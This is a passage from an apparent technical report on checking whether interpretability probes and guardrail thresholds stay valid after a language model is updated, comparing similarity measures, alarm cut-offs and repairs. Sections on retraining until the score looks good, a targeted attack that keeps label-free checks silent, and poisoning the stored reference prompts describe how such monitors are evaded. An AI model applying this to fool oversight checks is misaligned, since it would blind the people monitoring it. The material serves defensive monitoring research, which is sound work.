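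The contrast is useful for choosing an alarm because, on real data, a label-free measure of geometry gave almost no information about one particular direction, while a measure that used task information gave a great deal. But the experiment doesn't show whether a steering vector still works after retraining, because every vector came from the same model that it steered. The experiment also measured a classifier's accuracy rather than effects on generated text.

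### No measure wins across tasks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader comparison, covering 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether less similar models also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. The other four set in advance which models or layers should be more similar. One uses groups of models trained on data that leaks the correct label at a different rate for each group, and a good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar. In another, a good measure should rate neighbouring layers of a model as more similar than distant ones.

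Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had favoured, stayed in the top half throughout. The share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common, a measure few people use, ranked first for vision.

The language tests include SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first four rows below are rank correlations over pairs of fine-tuned copies. The last two rows show how well similarity separates the groups with different leaks, where 1 is perfect.

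| Test on SmolLM2 | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference, MNLI | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy difference, SST-2 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Output difference, MNLI | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Output difference, SST-2 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Leaked labels, MNLI | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Leaked labels, SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

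Of the four measures, CKA tracks output differences best on one dataset but is close to useless on the other. Preprocessing matters about as much as the choice of measure. Keeping the overall size of the activations when computing Procrustes distance raises its correlation with output differences on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.60.

In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) reran parts of this benchmark with measures that combine several layers. They converted each layer's table of similarities into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs, multiplied the resulting tables across several layers, and compared the products using CKA or a related measure called distance correlation. On SmolLM2 and SST-2, the distance-correlation version raised the correlation with output differences to 0.74. The CKA version also did better than the older measures on antonyms, Ding and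 colleagues' hardest test, with 0.41 compared with 0.24 for Procrustes.

These gains depend on the task as well. The multi-layer CKA did worse than ordinary CKA on two image classifiers and on BERT's outputs. The best choice of layers also varied, with widely spaced layers working best for accuracy and the deepest ones for outputs. A team monitoring a new model wouldn't know in advance which to use. For a probe that reads one layer, including others may only weaken the signal.

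Both benchmarks mostly compare models trained separately, whereas retraining derives a new model from the one the interpretability tool was built for. Klabunde and colleagues deliberately limited the accuracy and output tests to models that differ only in their random seed, and they used only the last hidden layer. None of the 24 measures compares activations in their original coordinates, as the raw cosine and the mean shift of each dimension do.

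### Equal drift, different consequences

The meaning of the drift also depends on the training objective. Tonmoy fine-tuned E5, an embedding model for search, with two objectives. Contrastive training, which E5's developers used originally, moves the embedding of a query closer to that of the passage that answers it. Masked-word training teaches the model to predict hidden words. The table gives the change in search quality on two benchmarks, in points out of 100.

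| Change to E5 | CKA with the original | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked words, LoRA, Wikipedia text | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, LoRA, MS MARCO text | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

The two badly damaged models also have the lowest CKA, and a cut-off of 0.83 would separate them from the rest. Tonmoy therefore goes too far in describing the drift across the models as matched and concluding that CKA can't tell them apart. The models in the first two rows are better matched, with almost identical CKA, but the noise did nearly five times as much damage on NFCorpus.

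An alarm on drift would have fired for the BERT update that improved search most. More training on BERT's original task, guessing masked words, preserved 84% of each text's ten nearest neighbours and improved search on NFCorpus by 1.2 points. Contrastive training preserved only 32% of the neighbours and improved search by 16 points.

In all of these cases the new model encodes both the queries and the passages, so the scores measure the model's own ability, not the performance of a frozen tool. In a control from the same study, a random LoRA add-on of the same size as the trained one left CKA at 0.9998, compared with 0.884 for the trained add-on. Raju describes the LoRA perturbations by their rank and initial scale and mentions no training data. If they were random too, the false-alarm rates measured on them may not carry over to real fine-tuning.

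Tonmoy recommends using these measures to detect change, and recording each update's training objective so that a team compares drift only between updates of the same kind.

### Which measure for which question

| Question | Measure with the best support | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do two fine-tuned siblings of a language model behave differently? | CKA or distance correlation | Results vary widely between datasets |
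| Has noise destroyed information that a fresh classifier needs? | CKA, Procrustes or Shesha, each with its own cut-off | Artificial damage only |
| Has anything changed, however slightly? | Procrustes; raw cosine if rotations count | Raw cosine is missing from these comparisons |
| Does a frozen probe still rank prompts correctly? | None | No comparison of measures |
| Does a frozen threshold still hold? | None | CKA only, on ten updates |
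| Do old SAE labels and steering vectors still work? | None | No comparison of measures |

The last three questions matter most for a team with a frozen tool. Measures that detect rotations and shifts are probably the best suited to answering them, but these comparisons leave those measures out. Raju lists one such measure among the methods, a distance between the distributions of activations along 100 random directions, but reports no results for it.

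Duan's frozen-probe results for two models, twelve updates and six layers already provide much of the data for the missing experiment. Adding at most 144 similarity readings per measure and set of prompts would show which measure, if any, separates the stale probes from the working ones.

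## Setting the threshold

Even a measure that separated stale probes from working ones would need a cut-off before a team could act on it. No single cut-off, such as "recheck if CKA falls below 0.9", works across models, measures and tools.

### Why a universal cut-off fails

Setting a threshold is difficult partly because small samples inflate CKA. With 100 prompts and 1,152 dimensions, ordinary CKA is about 0.92 even for unrelated random activations, so a trigger set at 0.9 would probably not fire even if the two models had nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that a raw score means nothing without a baseline. They compared language models with image models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts. The correlation between raw CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86, but it fell to 0.45 after they corrected for the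 scores expected by chance.

Debiased CKA removes most of that problem but not the others. In the layer with 100 directions, losing one direction lowers CKA to 0.9975 or to 0.705, depending on the variance along that direction. Cloos and colleagues compared synthetic data with brain recordings and asked how high the similarity score had to be before a decoder could extract 90% of the recordings' task information from the synthetic data. The required score differed between their five datasets and, within a dataset, between measures.

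A fixed threshold can also give different results for different model families. In Raju's comparison of base and instruct models, a cut-off of 0.9 on debiased CKA would flag all six SmolLM pairs and none of the six Qwen pairs. SmolLM's developers may have changed their models more, but there is no evidence that probe failures follow the same split. In Raju's noise tests, the same noise level (0.10) lowered CKA by an average of 7.4% in language models and 3.9% in sentence-embedding models, so the average drop would exceed a 5% cut-off only in the language models.

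CKA gives the same score for two probes that read the same layer, even if only one needs recalibrating. A team therefore has to set the cut-off for its own measure, model, layer, prompts and tool. It can base the cut-off on the variation that harmless changes produce, on past failures, or on the relative harm of missed and unnecessary recalibrations.

### Measuring harmless variation

The team can begin by measuring how much the similarity score varies when nothing important has changed. The quickest test is to extract the old model's activations again with a different processor or batch size. A threshold within that range of variation would trigger recalibration after a harmless hardware change like the one Shire and Kim tested.

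Next, the team can draw new sets of reference prompts from the same source and recompute the score for one pair of models. If CKA ranges from 0.97 to 0.99 across the sets, whether a cut-off of 0.98 triggers recalibration will depend on which prompts happened to be drawn. The team should resample whole prompts rather than single tokens.

Neither test measures the effect of training, so the team also fine-tunes the old model several times on ordinary data. It revalidates the tool on each result, keeps the runs in which the tool still works, and sets the threshold at the largest drift among them. If the team keeps m runs and a new update of the same kind is also harmless, each of the m + 1 drift readings is equally likely to be the largest. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is 25% with three runs and 5% with 19.

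The team can't skip revalidation, because well-meant training data can still damage a tool. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiment, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it was 21 times the target. A team that counted both runs as benign would set a threshold that accepts a badly damaged guardrail.

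This method controls false alarms and says nothing about misses. A shift common to all prompts, for instance, leaves CKA inside any harmless range.

### Why separately trained networks are the wrong baseline

Benign fine-tunes take computing time, so a team may prefer an existing baseline. A common one is the gap between networks trained from different random seeds. Ding and colleagues used it in their BERT experiment, where it suited their question of whether a measure can distinguish an important change from random-seed noise.

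The similarity between two networks trained from different seeds is far too lax a threshold for comparing a model with its retrained versions. It triggers recalibration only when the retrained model differs from the original as much as a separately trained network would, and a frozen tool will usually have failed long before then. Suppose two seeds gave a CKA of 0.7 in the layer with one large direction and 99 small ones. With the threshold set at 0.7, retraining could delete all 99 small directions without triggering recalibration, because CKA would still be 0.709.

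Differences between seeds can also reflect real differences in behaviour rather than noise. Ding and colleagues found that the similarity measures picked up part of the gap in accuracy between BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds.

Gröger and colleagues use an even laxer baseline. They shuffle one model's prompts so that the rows no longer match, recompute the score 200 times, and take roughly the 95th percentile as the cut-off. This tests whether the two models are related at all. A retrained model will nearly always pass, however badly its interpretability tools have failed, because it started from the original model's weights. A recalibration trigger has to test whether the model has changed more than it would under harmless retraining, which shuffling can't simulate.

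Shire and Kim used a tighter baseline for a different purpose. They made three ordinary fine-tunes of one parent with different seeds, and treated an attacked model as inconspicuous only if its outputs were as close to those of an ordinary fine-tune as the ordinary fine-tunes' outputs were to each other. For activations, comparing fine-tunes of the same parent can mislead, because if every instruction fine-tune moves the activations the same way, the siblings will agree closely even though each has moved far from the parent. The harmless readings should therefore compare parent with child, as the trigger does.

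### Using past failures

A team that has records of tools going stale can list the drift measured in each case and set the threshold at the smallest value, so that it catches all the known failures.

Even if the trigger catches 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. With a miss rate of m, it would catch all 20 with probability (1 − m)²⁰, which is 5% when m is 0.139.

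| Independent past failures, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 19 caught out of 20, the limit rises to 22%.

The limits still hold if the team used the same failures to set the cut-off, as long as the cut-off was the only thing it chose with them. If the team also used them to pick the best-performing combination of measure, layer and prompt set, it needs new failures to test that combination.

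The failures must also be independent, and Duan's mostly come in pairs. When a LoRA add-on caused a large drop in AUROC either as a separate add-on or merged into the weights, it did so both ways in 98% of cases. Twenty failures made up of ten such pairs count as little more than ten independent ones, which puts the limit near 26%. If 20 stale probes all came from four fine-tunes, the number of independent failures could be close to four.

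A cut-off that catches every known failure may also flag almost every harmless update. A CKA trigger would have to fire at 0.993 to catch the Llama update that roughly tripled false positives, and many harmless fine-tunes probably score below that. The team therefore also needs similarity scores from updates after which the tools still worked, so it can count the false alarms each cut-off would cause.

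Those readings also allow a fair comparison between measures. The team sets each measure's cut-off so that all of them raise the same number of false alarms on the same working tools, then compares how many stale tools each one misses. Shire and Kim set the cut-off for one of their checks this way, taking the smallest value that gave no more false alarms than a rival check over 603 readings from ordinary fine-tunes.

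### Using costs

Let C be the cost of revalidating a tool, M the cost of leaving a stale one in use, and p the probability that the tool is stale, given everything the team knows. Skipping the check costs pM on average. Checking costs C, assuming that the check finds any problem and the team then fixes it. So the team should revalidate when

p > C / M.

If missing a stale tool is 20 times as bad as running a check, the team should check any tool with more than a 5% chance of being stale.

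Before any measurement, p is the base rate for that kind of update. Duan found that 1.9% of probes had a large drop in AUROC after quantisation and 43% after LoRA fine-tuning. The table applies these rates to 100 updates. The unit of loss is one check, and a miss counts as 20.

| Policy | Cost after quantisation | Cost after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 38 | 860 |
| Always check | 100 | 100 |
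| Check when a trigger fires (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9) | 15 | 130 |
| Check when a trigger fires (sensitivity 0.5, specificity 0.9) | 30 | 457 |

After quantisation, even the poor trigger beats both simple policies. After LoRA, the good trigger is worse than checking every time, because the harm from the 4.3 stale tools it misses outweighs the effort saved by skipping checks. With a specificity of 0.9, it would need a sensitivity of about 0.94 to justify skipping a check. This agrees with Duan's advice to revalidate by default after fine-tuning.

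The result depends heavily on M, which is hard to estimate, especially when the harm falls on people outside the team. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a check, the limit is 1%, which the base rate after quantisation already exceeds. Duan's rates also count losses of AUROC. A guardrail that blocks prompts automatically needs a base rate for its own criterion. Of Shire and Kim's 18 frozen thresholds, 11 failed their criterion.

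A team can refine p without running the new model. Duan trained predictors of the change in AUROC on facts known before the update was evaluated. Predictions from basic facts, such as the monitored property, the kind of update and the layer, had a rank correlation of 0.669 with the actual change. Adding the old probe's performance and the geometry of the old activations raised it to 0.703. When only 30% of the cases could be checked, ranking them by predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler orderings did. A similarity reading is worth having only if it can move p across C/M after the team has used this information.

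### What silence means

When a trigger stays silent, the probability that the tool is nevertheless stale depends on the base rate π, the sensitivity s and the specificity c:

P(stale | silent) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c].

Suppose half of all updates damage the tool, and the trigger has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of 100 updates, 50 are damaging, and the trigger misses 5 of them. It also doesn't fire for 45 of the 50 harmless updates. So in 5 of the 50 cases where the trigger doesn't fire, or 10%, the update has damaged the tool.

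| Trigger | Base rate 1.9% | Base rate 43% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 90% | 1.1% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Sensitivity 1.9%, specificity 100% | 1.9% | 42.5% | 49.5% |

The last row uses the sensitivity and specificity that Shire and Kim measured for an alarm based on Duan's AUROC criteria. They counted a frozen threshold as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, so the base rates in that row are for this kind of damage, not for large drops in AUROC. A team can trust the alarm when it fires but learns almost nothing when it doesn't, since a 50% chance of damage only falls to 49.5%.

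In that test, the base rate of damage was 66%, or about 103 of 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. The AUROC alarm left that chance unchanged. A different check, which estimates the false-positive rate from the probe's own scores, had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%. When it didn't fire, the chance of damage fell to 15%. Shire and Kim don't give these figures for a CKA trigger, so nobody can fill in a row for one yet.

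Uncertainty about a trigger's sensitivity makes it uncertain how often a tool is stale when the trigger doesn't fire. If a trigger has caught all 20 past failures, its specificity is 90%, and half of updates damage the tool, the tool could still be stale in up to 13% of the cases where the trigger doesn't fire. The team can estimate this share directly by revalidating the tool in a random sample of those cases. If it checks 30 and finds no stale tools, the share is probably below 10%.

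### Testing many layers

A large model may have 32 layers. If a team tests each one with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the layers behave independently, the chance of at least one false alarm after a harmless update is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

The simplest correction divides 5% by 32, which allows each layer a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%. But estimating a rate that small would take 639 harmless fine-tunes by the 1/(m + 1) rule. The correction is also too strict, because neighbouring layers tend to drift together, so their false alarms overlap more than they would if the layers were independent.

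A better method is to record the largest drift across all layers for each harmless fine-tune and set the cut-off from those maxima. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole model, with no separate correction for correlation between layers. Some layers naturally vary more than others, so the team should first divide each layer's drift by that layer's spread across the harmless runs. Otherwise the most variable layer will determine nearly every maximum.

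Gröger and colleagues apply the same idea to the highest similarity between any two layers of two models. They use the same shuffle of the prompts for every layer, so the shuffled data keep the correlations between layers. In their simulations with unrelated data, the highest raw score rose with the number of layers. Correcting the maximum removed this increase, but correcting each pair of layers separately did not.

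Any correction makes the trigger less sensitive at the layer that matters. Using the maximum across layers can also raise an alarm over damage elsewhere. This could have happened in the update from Mistral v0.1 to v0.2, where the guardrail still worked at its own layer. A team with one probe at one layer should base the decision on that layer alone, which requires no correction. The maximum is suited to general monitoring, for example when SAEs cover most of the layers.

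### Slow drift

Developers often update a model many times. If the team compares each version only with the one before, a series of small changes can break a tool without any single comparison looking unusual.

Suppose each update moves all benign scores up by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the threshold started at a 1% false-positive rate. The first update raises the rate to 1.3%, which hardly anyone would notice. After ten updates the scores have moved a full standard deviation and the rate is 9.2%.

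The raw cosine can behave the same way. If each version has a cosine of 0.995 with the last, the activations turn by about 5.7 degrees per update. Ten turns in the same direction add up to 57 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.54 with the starting point. If each turn is at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosine after ten is still 0.95. The ten readings are identical in both cases, so only a direct comparison with the starting point can distinguish them.

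The reference should therefore be the checkpoint on which the team fitted the tool. The team should move the reference to a newer checkpoint only after refitting the tool there, not just because the tool passed a recheck. A guardrail that passes at 1.9 times its original false-positive rate is already close to the limit of 2, and the next small shift will take it over.

Frequent updates also give the trigger more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless update has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 independent harmless updates is about half.

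### Retraining until the score looks good

All these error rates assume that the developers did not use the trigger's score to choose the model. Once they know that a drift alarm delays a release, they may change the training run until the alarm stops.

Even simply retraining until a model raises no alarm makes stale tools more common among releases. Suppose the trigger has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and half of all training runs make the tool stale. If the team rechecks and repairs the tool after every alarm, 5 in 100 releases have a stale tool. If the team instead discards each model that raises an alarm and trains another, it releases only models that raised no alarm, and 10 in 100 of those have a stale tool. The problem is worse when the training recipe is the cause. If every run with that recipe makes the tool stale and the trigger misses a tenth of them independently, ten attempts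 have a 65% chance of producing at least one model that raises no alarm, and that model's tool is certain to be stale.

Optimising the score directly is more dangerous, because it favours changes that the measure can't detect. A penalty on low CKA doesn't discourage a rotation or a common shift. Davari and colleagues trained a network towards chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs nearly the same, so developers can change the score without a matching change in the model's behaviour.

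Shire and Kim's targeted attack shows that a check's error rate on ordinary updates is a poor guide to how it will perform on a model trained to look normal. In the three runs where the attack succeeded, the AUROC alarm did not fire, and neither did the check that had caught 92% of damaged cases in ordinary updates. The second check uses only benign prompts, and the attack was trained to leave their scores unchanged.

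Keeping some reference prompts secret from the developers helps if they have overfitted to the known ones, but not if the model has changed in a way the measure can't detect. CKA, for example, ignores a rotation on any set of prompts. If the score influenced which model the developers kept, the team should revalidate the tool regardless of the score. To use the trigger again under those conditions, the team would have to estimate new error rates from models selected the same way.

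## Checks that read the tool itself, and what to do when they fire

A similarity measure such as CKA describes a whole layer, while a frozen probe uses only one direction in it. To compute CKA, a team has to run its reference prompts through the new model and record the activations at the probe's layer. Scoring those prompts with the frozen probe then takes little extra computation, just one weighted sum per prompt, and shows directly how many benign prompts now cross the threshold. Low compute, the usual argument for similarity measures, is therefore not a reason to use one instead of checking the probe's own scores.

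### The shift along the probe's direction

If retraining moves the average benign activation by d, the average benign score of a linear probe with weight vector w moves by exactly w · d. Dividing that by the old standard deviation of the benign scores gives the projected mean shift. A value of 0.5 means the average benign score is now half a standard deviation closer to the threshold.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of shift closely tracked probe failure. They fine-tuned six chat models on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing harmful requests, then applied probes fitted on the original models without refitting them. In 72 test cases, the probes kept an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995, but at their original thresholds, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 cases. Accuracy was lower the further the average score had moved,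 measured in standard deviations of the old scores (rank correlation −0.80).

The average alone misses a change in spread. The variance of the probe's scores is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the benign activations, so a team that stored only means and covariances can still compute both the average and the variance. When Shire and Kim repeated their calculation on their second set of updates, shifting and stretching the scores reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer. Shifting alone did so in 73%.

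### The estimated-rate check

Shire and Kim turned these two numbers into an alarm. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the frozen probe's scores on the stored benign prompts under the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ the same under the new one. If Φ̄(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations above its mean, then

G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

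estimates how many times larger the false-positive rate has become. The alarm fires when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim average G over five probes fitted to different samples of the training prompts.

Suppose the old benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.326, which flags 1% of them. After retraining, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.1. The threshold is now (2.326 − 0.5)/1.1 = 1.66 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags Φ̄(1.66), or about 4.8%, of benign scores. G is about 4.8, so the alarm fires. The change in mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the change in standard deviation alone to 1.7%. If this happened along a small direction of the earlier 100-direction layer, CKA would be 0.9999.

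Shire and Kim compared the check with four others on the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer in their first set. Damage again means a false-positive rate that at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule, from Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
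| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule needs labelled prompts, while the other four need only benign ones. The direct count compares how many stored benign prompts score above the threshold before and after the update. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for any change in the distribution of benign scores. It caught nearly all the damaged cases but also raised an alarm in almost half of the undamaged ones, because the distribution can change without many scores crossing the threshold. Average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's performance without labels, missed half the damaged cases at its cut-off. It ranked the cases slightly better than G did (an AUROC of 0.965 against 0.952), so a different cut-off might have made it competitive.

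The direct count and the estimated rate, G, are about equally good here. At a 1% target, the count depends on about ten prompts in 1,000, and on only two if the team stored 200. G uses every score, and it ranked the cases better than the count did when Shire and Kim cut the stored set to 200. But G assumes a normal distribution, and in eight of nine cases the benign scores had a heavier upper tail. When Shire and Kim added a constant to every score, G still caught 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the undamaged ones. At least 80% of those false alarms came from downward shifts. The cause is still unclear. Shire and Kim suspected the heavy tail, but the errors were not larger in the cases with heavier tails. A team with 1,000 or more stored prompts should compute both numbers and look more closely if they disagree.

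The check was also less accurate on some updates than the pooled rates indicate. For the update from Qwen2.5 7B to its instruct version, it found about one of the three damaged layers. For the Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 base update, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers. All 156 combinations come from nine cases, and Shire and Kim give no interval for the rates.

The same check can work for an SAE latent with an alarm threshold. The direct count is better here because a latent that is zero on most tokens is far from normally distributed.

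### Predicting staleness before running the new model

Duan's predictor needs even less, since it uses only facts available before anyone evaluates the updated model. They fall into four groups:

- The case itself: the model, the monitored property, the kind of update and the layer.
- The old probe's quality: its AUROC, its calibration and its recall at low false-positive rates.
- Signs of fragility, such as how far the old AUROC stood above the 0.75 minimum, or whether the fine-tune targeted the property that the probe monitors.
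- The geometry of the old activations: the length of w, the distance between the averages of the two classes, the ratio of the variance between classes to the variance within them, and how clearly the probe separated its training examples.

None of these is a similarity measure. Even the geometric features are computed from the old model alone, and Duan did not test whether adding CKA would improve the prediction.

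With all four groups, the average error was 0.024 in AUROC, about half of the 0.05 drop that Duan counts as large. That is accurate enough to sort cases by risk, but not to rule out a large drop when the predicted drop is close to 0.05. Duan also tested the predictor on kinds of cases that were not in its training data, and compared it with the best simple average over similar past cases. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes in AUROC.

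| Left out of training | Best simple average | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Duan counted a gain of at least 0.05 as success, and the predictor fell short only when the model was new to it. Most teams would face that case, because Duan studied only two models and theirs is neither. A table of past failure rates, by property and kind of update, would serve them nearly as well as the predictor. The predictor also forecasts AUROC, so it is little help with a guardrail whose threshold has drifted.

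### What benign prompts cannot reveal

Benign prompts can show whether the false-positive rate has changed, but not whether the detection rate has. Suppose benign scores stay the same while the harmful prompts' average falls from three standard deviations above the benign average to two. G is 1 and the direct count doesn't change, but the share of harmful prompts the guardrail catches drops from 75% to 37%.

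One set of benign prompts may not even represent other benign prompts. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, Shire and Kim's frozen guardrail flagged 1.17 times as many benign WildGuardMix prompts as before, well within the limits, but 2.18 times as many of XSTest's safe prompts, which sound harmful. A team that stored only ordinary benign prompts would have missed the second increase.

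Someone who controls an update can also shape it so that checks without labels stay silent.

The team therefore needs labelled harmful prompts for each category of harm. If one category makes up 5% of the harmful prompts and its detection falls from 75% to zero, overall detection falls by less than four percentage points. Each set can be small. Shire and Kim held back between 47 and 99 labelled prompts for each of three categories and used the largest fall in detection in any category as the alarm signal. In their targeted attack on a guardrail, this check caught all eight cases in which the stronger version of the attack cut detection of the targeted category by at least 10 points at both the old threshold and a reset one. The alarm level allowed no false alarms on their ordinary fine-tunes.

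They designed this check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it. Its estimates of the loss were also within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases. Such errors are expected with so few prompts, since with 50 prompts and a true detection rate of 75%, the measured rate has a standard error of about six points. Small prompt sets can reveal a large drop in a category's detection rate, but not a small one. They protect only the categories they cover, and only while the people who produce the update don't know which prompts they contain.

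### Repairs, from cheapest to dearest

**Resetting the threshold** takes one run of the stored benign prompts through the new model. The team sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach and leaves the probe unchanged. In the worked case, the new threshold is 0.5 + 2.326 × 1.1 = 3.06. When Shire and Kim did this for the nine cases in their first set, the false-positive rate averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Any single reset is less exact, because with 1,000 prompts the rate varies by about 0.3 percentage points around a 1% target.

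Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection. If the harmful prompts in the worked case started with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and moved and stretched along with the benign ones, the guardrail caught 75% of them before the update. After the update, it catches 86% at the old threshold and 66% at the new one. The reset also cut detection in Shire and Kim's worst case, the Mistral 7B v0.1 instruct update, from 79% to 35%, below the 40% from before the update.

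Resetting a probe's threshold can work poorly after a harsher fine-tune, as it did for some of Lee and colleagues' models. They recalibrated the threshold on benign prompts alone and tested the probes on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts per case. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%, while flagging every prompt without a probe would have scored 67%.

The reset also depends heavily on a clean reference set, because only the highest-scoring prompts determine the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the threshold rose above the score of every benign prompt, and the guardrail then caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. Replacing 0.5% was enough to lower detection by 10 percentage points in four of the nine cases. Harmful prompts misfiled as benign would usually raise the threshold less, since not all of them score so high. The team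 should restrict who can edit the stored set. Because so few prompts matter, a person can also read the 20 highest-scoring ones before accepting a new threshold.

Live traffic is a poor substitute for stored prompts. A team could keep the threshold at the same percentile of recent traffic scores. This worked in Shire and Kim's test when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the new threshold was far too high. The false-positive rate fell to 0.12 to 0.31 times its target, and on Aegis the guardrail caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

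**Recentring the inputs** means subtracting the new model's average activation instead of the old model's. For a single linear probe, this adds the same constant to every score, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold and cannot change AUROC. It is more useful when several tools read the same layer, because one correction works for all of them, including an SAE.

The new average must come from prompts with the same mix of classes as the old one. Shire and Kim's probes had subtracted the average of a set that was half harmful. Recomputing the means and standard deviations on a set with the same balance brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target, and the means alone accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. When they were recomputed on traffic that was 99% benign, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on Aegis and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix.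 If benign scores average 0 and harmful ones 3, the balanced average is 1.5. Subtracting the benign average instead has the same effect as raising the average benign score from 0 to 1.5, which puts a fifth of benign prompts over a threshold of 2.326.

**Realigning the activations** can repair damage to the ranking. The team fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones on unlabelled prompts, then runs the frozen probe on the mapped activations. Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe, and it repaired all 111 that needed it. Probes for personal information, the most fragile kind, returned to an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on using the same prompts for both models. Dingeto's affine maps also restored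 the probes in all nine cases tested, though on much smaller models.

Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or brings it above 0.70, but does not consider the operating point. Shire and Kim also looked at the operating point, using either a rotation fitted by the Procrustes method or a ridge map, which is a linear map fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. No probe was stale by Duan's criteria after either repair, but the frozen probes had already met those criteria without repair. The table shows how often the false-positive rate at the old threshold was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

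| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second set | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

A team that realigns therefore has to remeasure the false-positive rate and often reset the threshold too. Duan's repair ladder starts with realignment, before any adjustment to the scores. That order makes sense when the measure is AUROC, which moving a threshold cannot improve. For a guardrail, resetting the threshold should come first, because it takes less work and the ranking is often intact. But realignment is much less sensitive to contamination. When harmful prompts made up 1% or less of the reference set, the false-positive rate after realignment at least doubled or halved in only 5 of 162 tests.

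**Refitting the probe** requires labelled examples and produces a new tool with its own threshold and reference set. It also shows whether a probe can still detect the concept at that layer. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, with an extra objective that kept the presence of chosen words easy for a linear probe to detect, then continued training without it. A fresh probe's AUROC fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps, and to about 0.80 after 2,000. No map or threshold could have restored a frozen probe to its former accuracy in that case, so the team would have to try another layer or another method.

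There is less evidence that any of these repairs work for SAEs. Lim and colleagues' results with a rotated dictionary are discouraging for realignment, and someone still has to check the latents' names even after continued training.

### A procedure for one update

The steps below assume a guardrail probe and a team that stored the items listed earlier when it fitted the tool.

1. **Write down what changed.** Record the kind of update and any change to the chat template, system text or tokeniser. Find out whether the probe's scores influenced the training. If they did, go straight to full revalidation. If there are many tools, use past failure rates for the property and kind of update to decide which to check first.

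2. **Test the equipment.** Run a few reference prompts through the old model again and compare the activations with the stored ones. The raw cosine should be almost exactly 1, and the means and norms should match. This is a good use of the plain activation statistics, because a missing padding mask or a wrong layer index will show up here and could otherwise pass for drift.

3. **Run the reference prompts through the new model.** Include ordinary benign prompts, benign prompts that sound harmful, and the labelled harmful prompts in each category. Record every layer, since that requires only storage.

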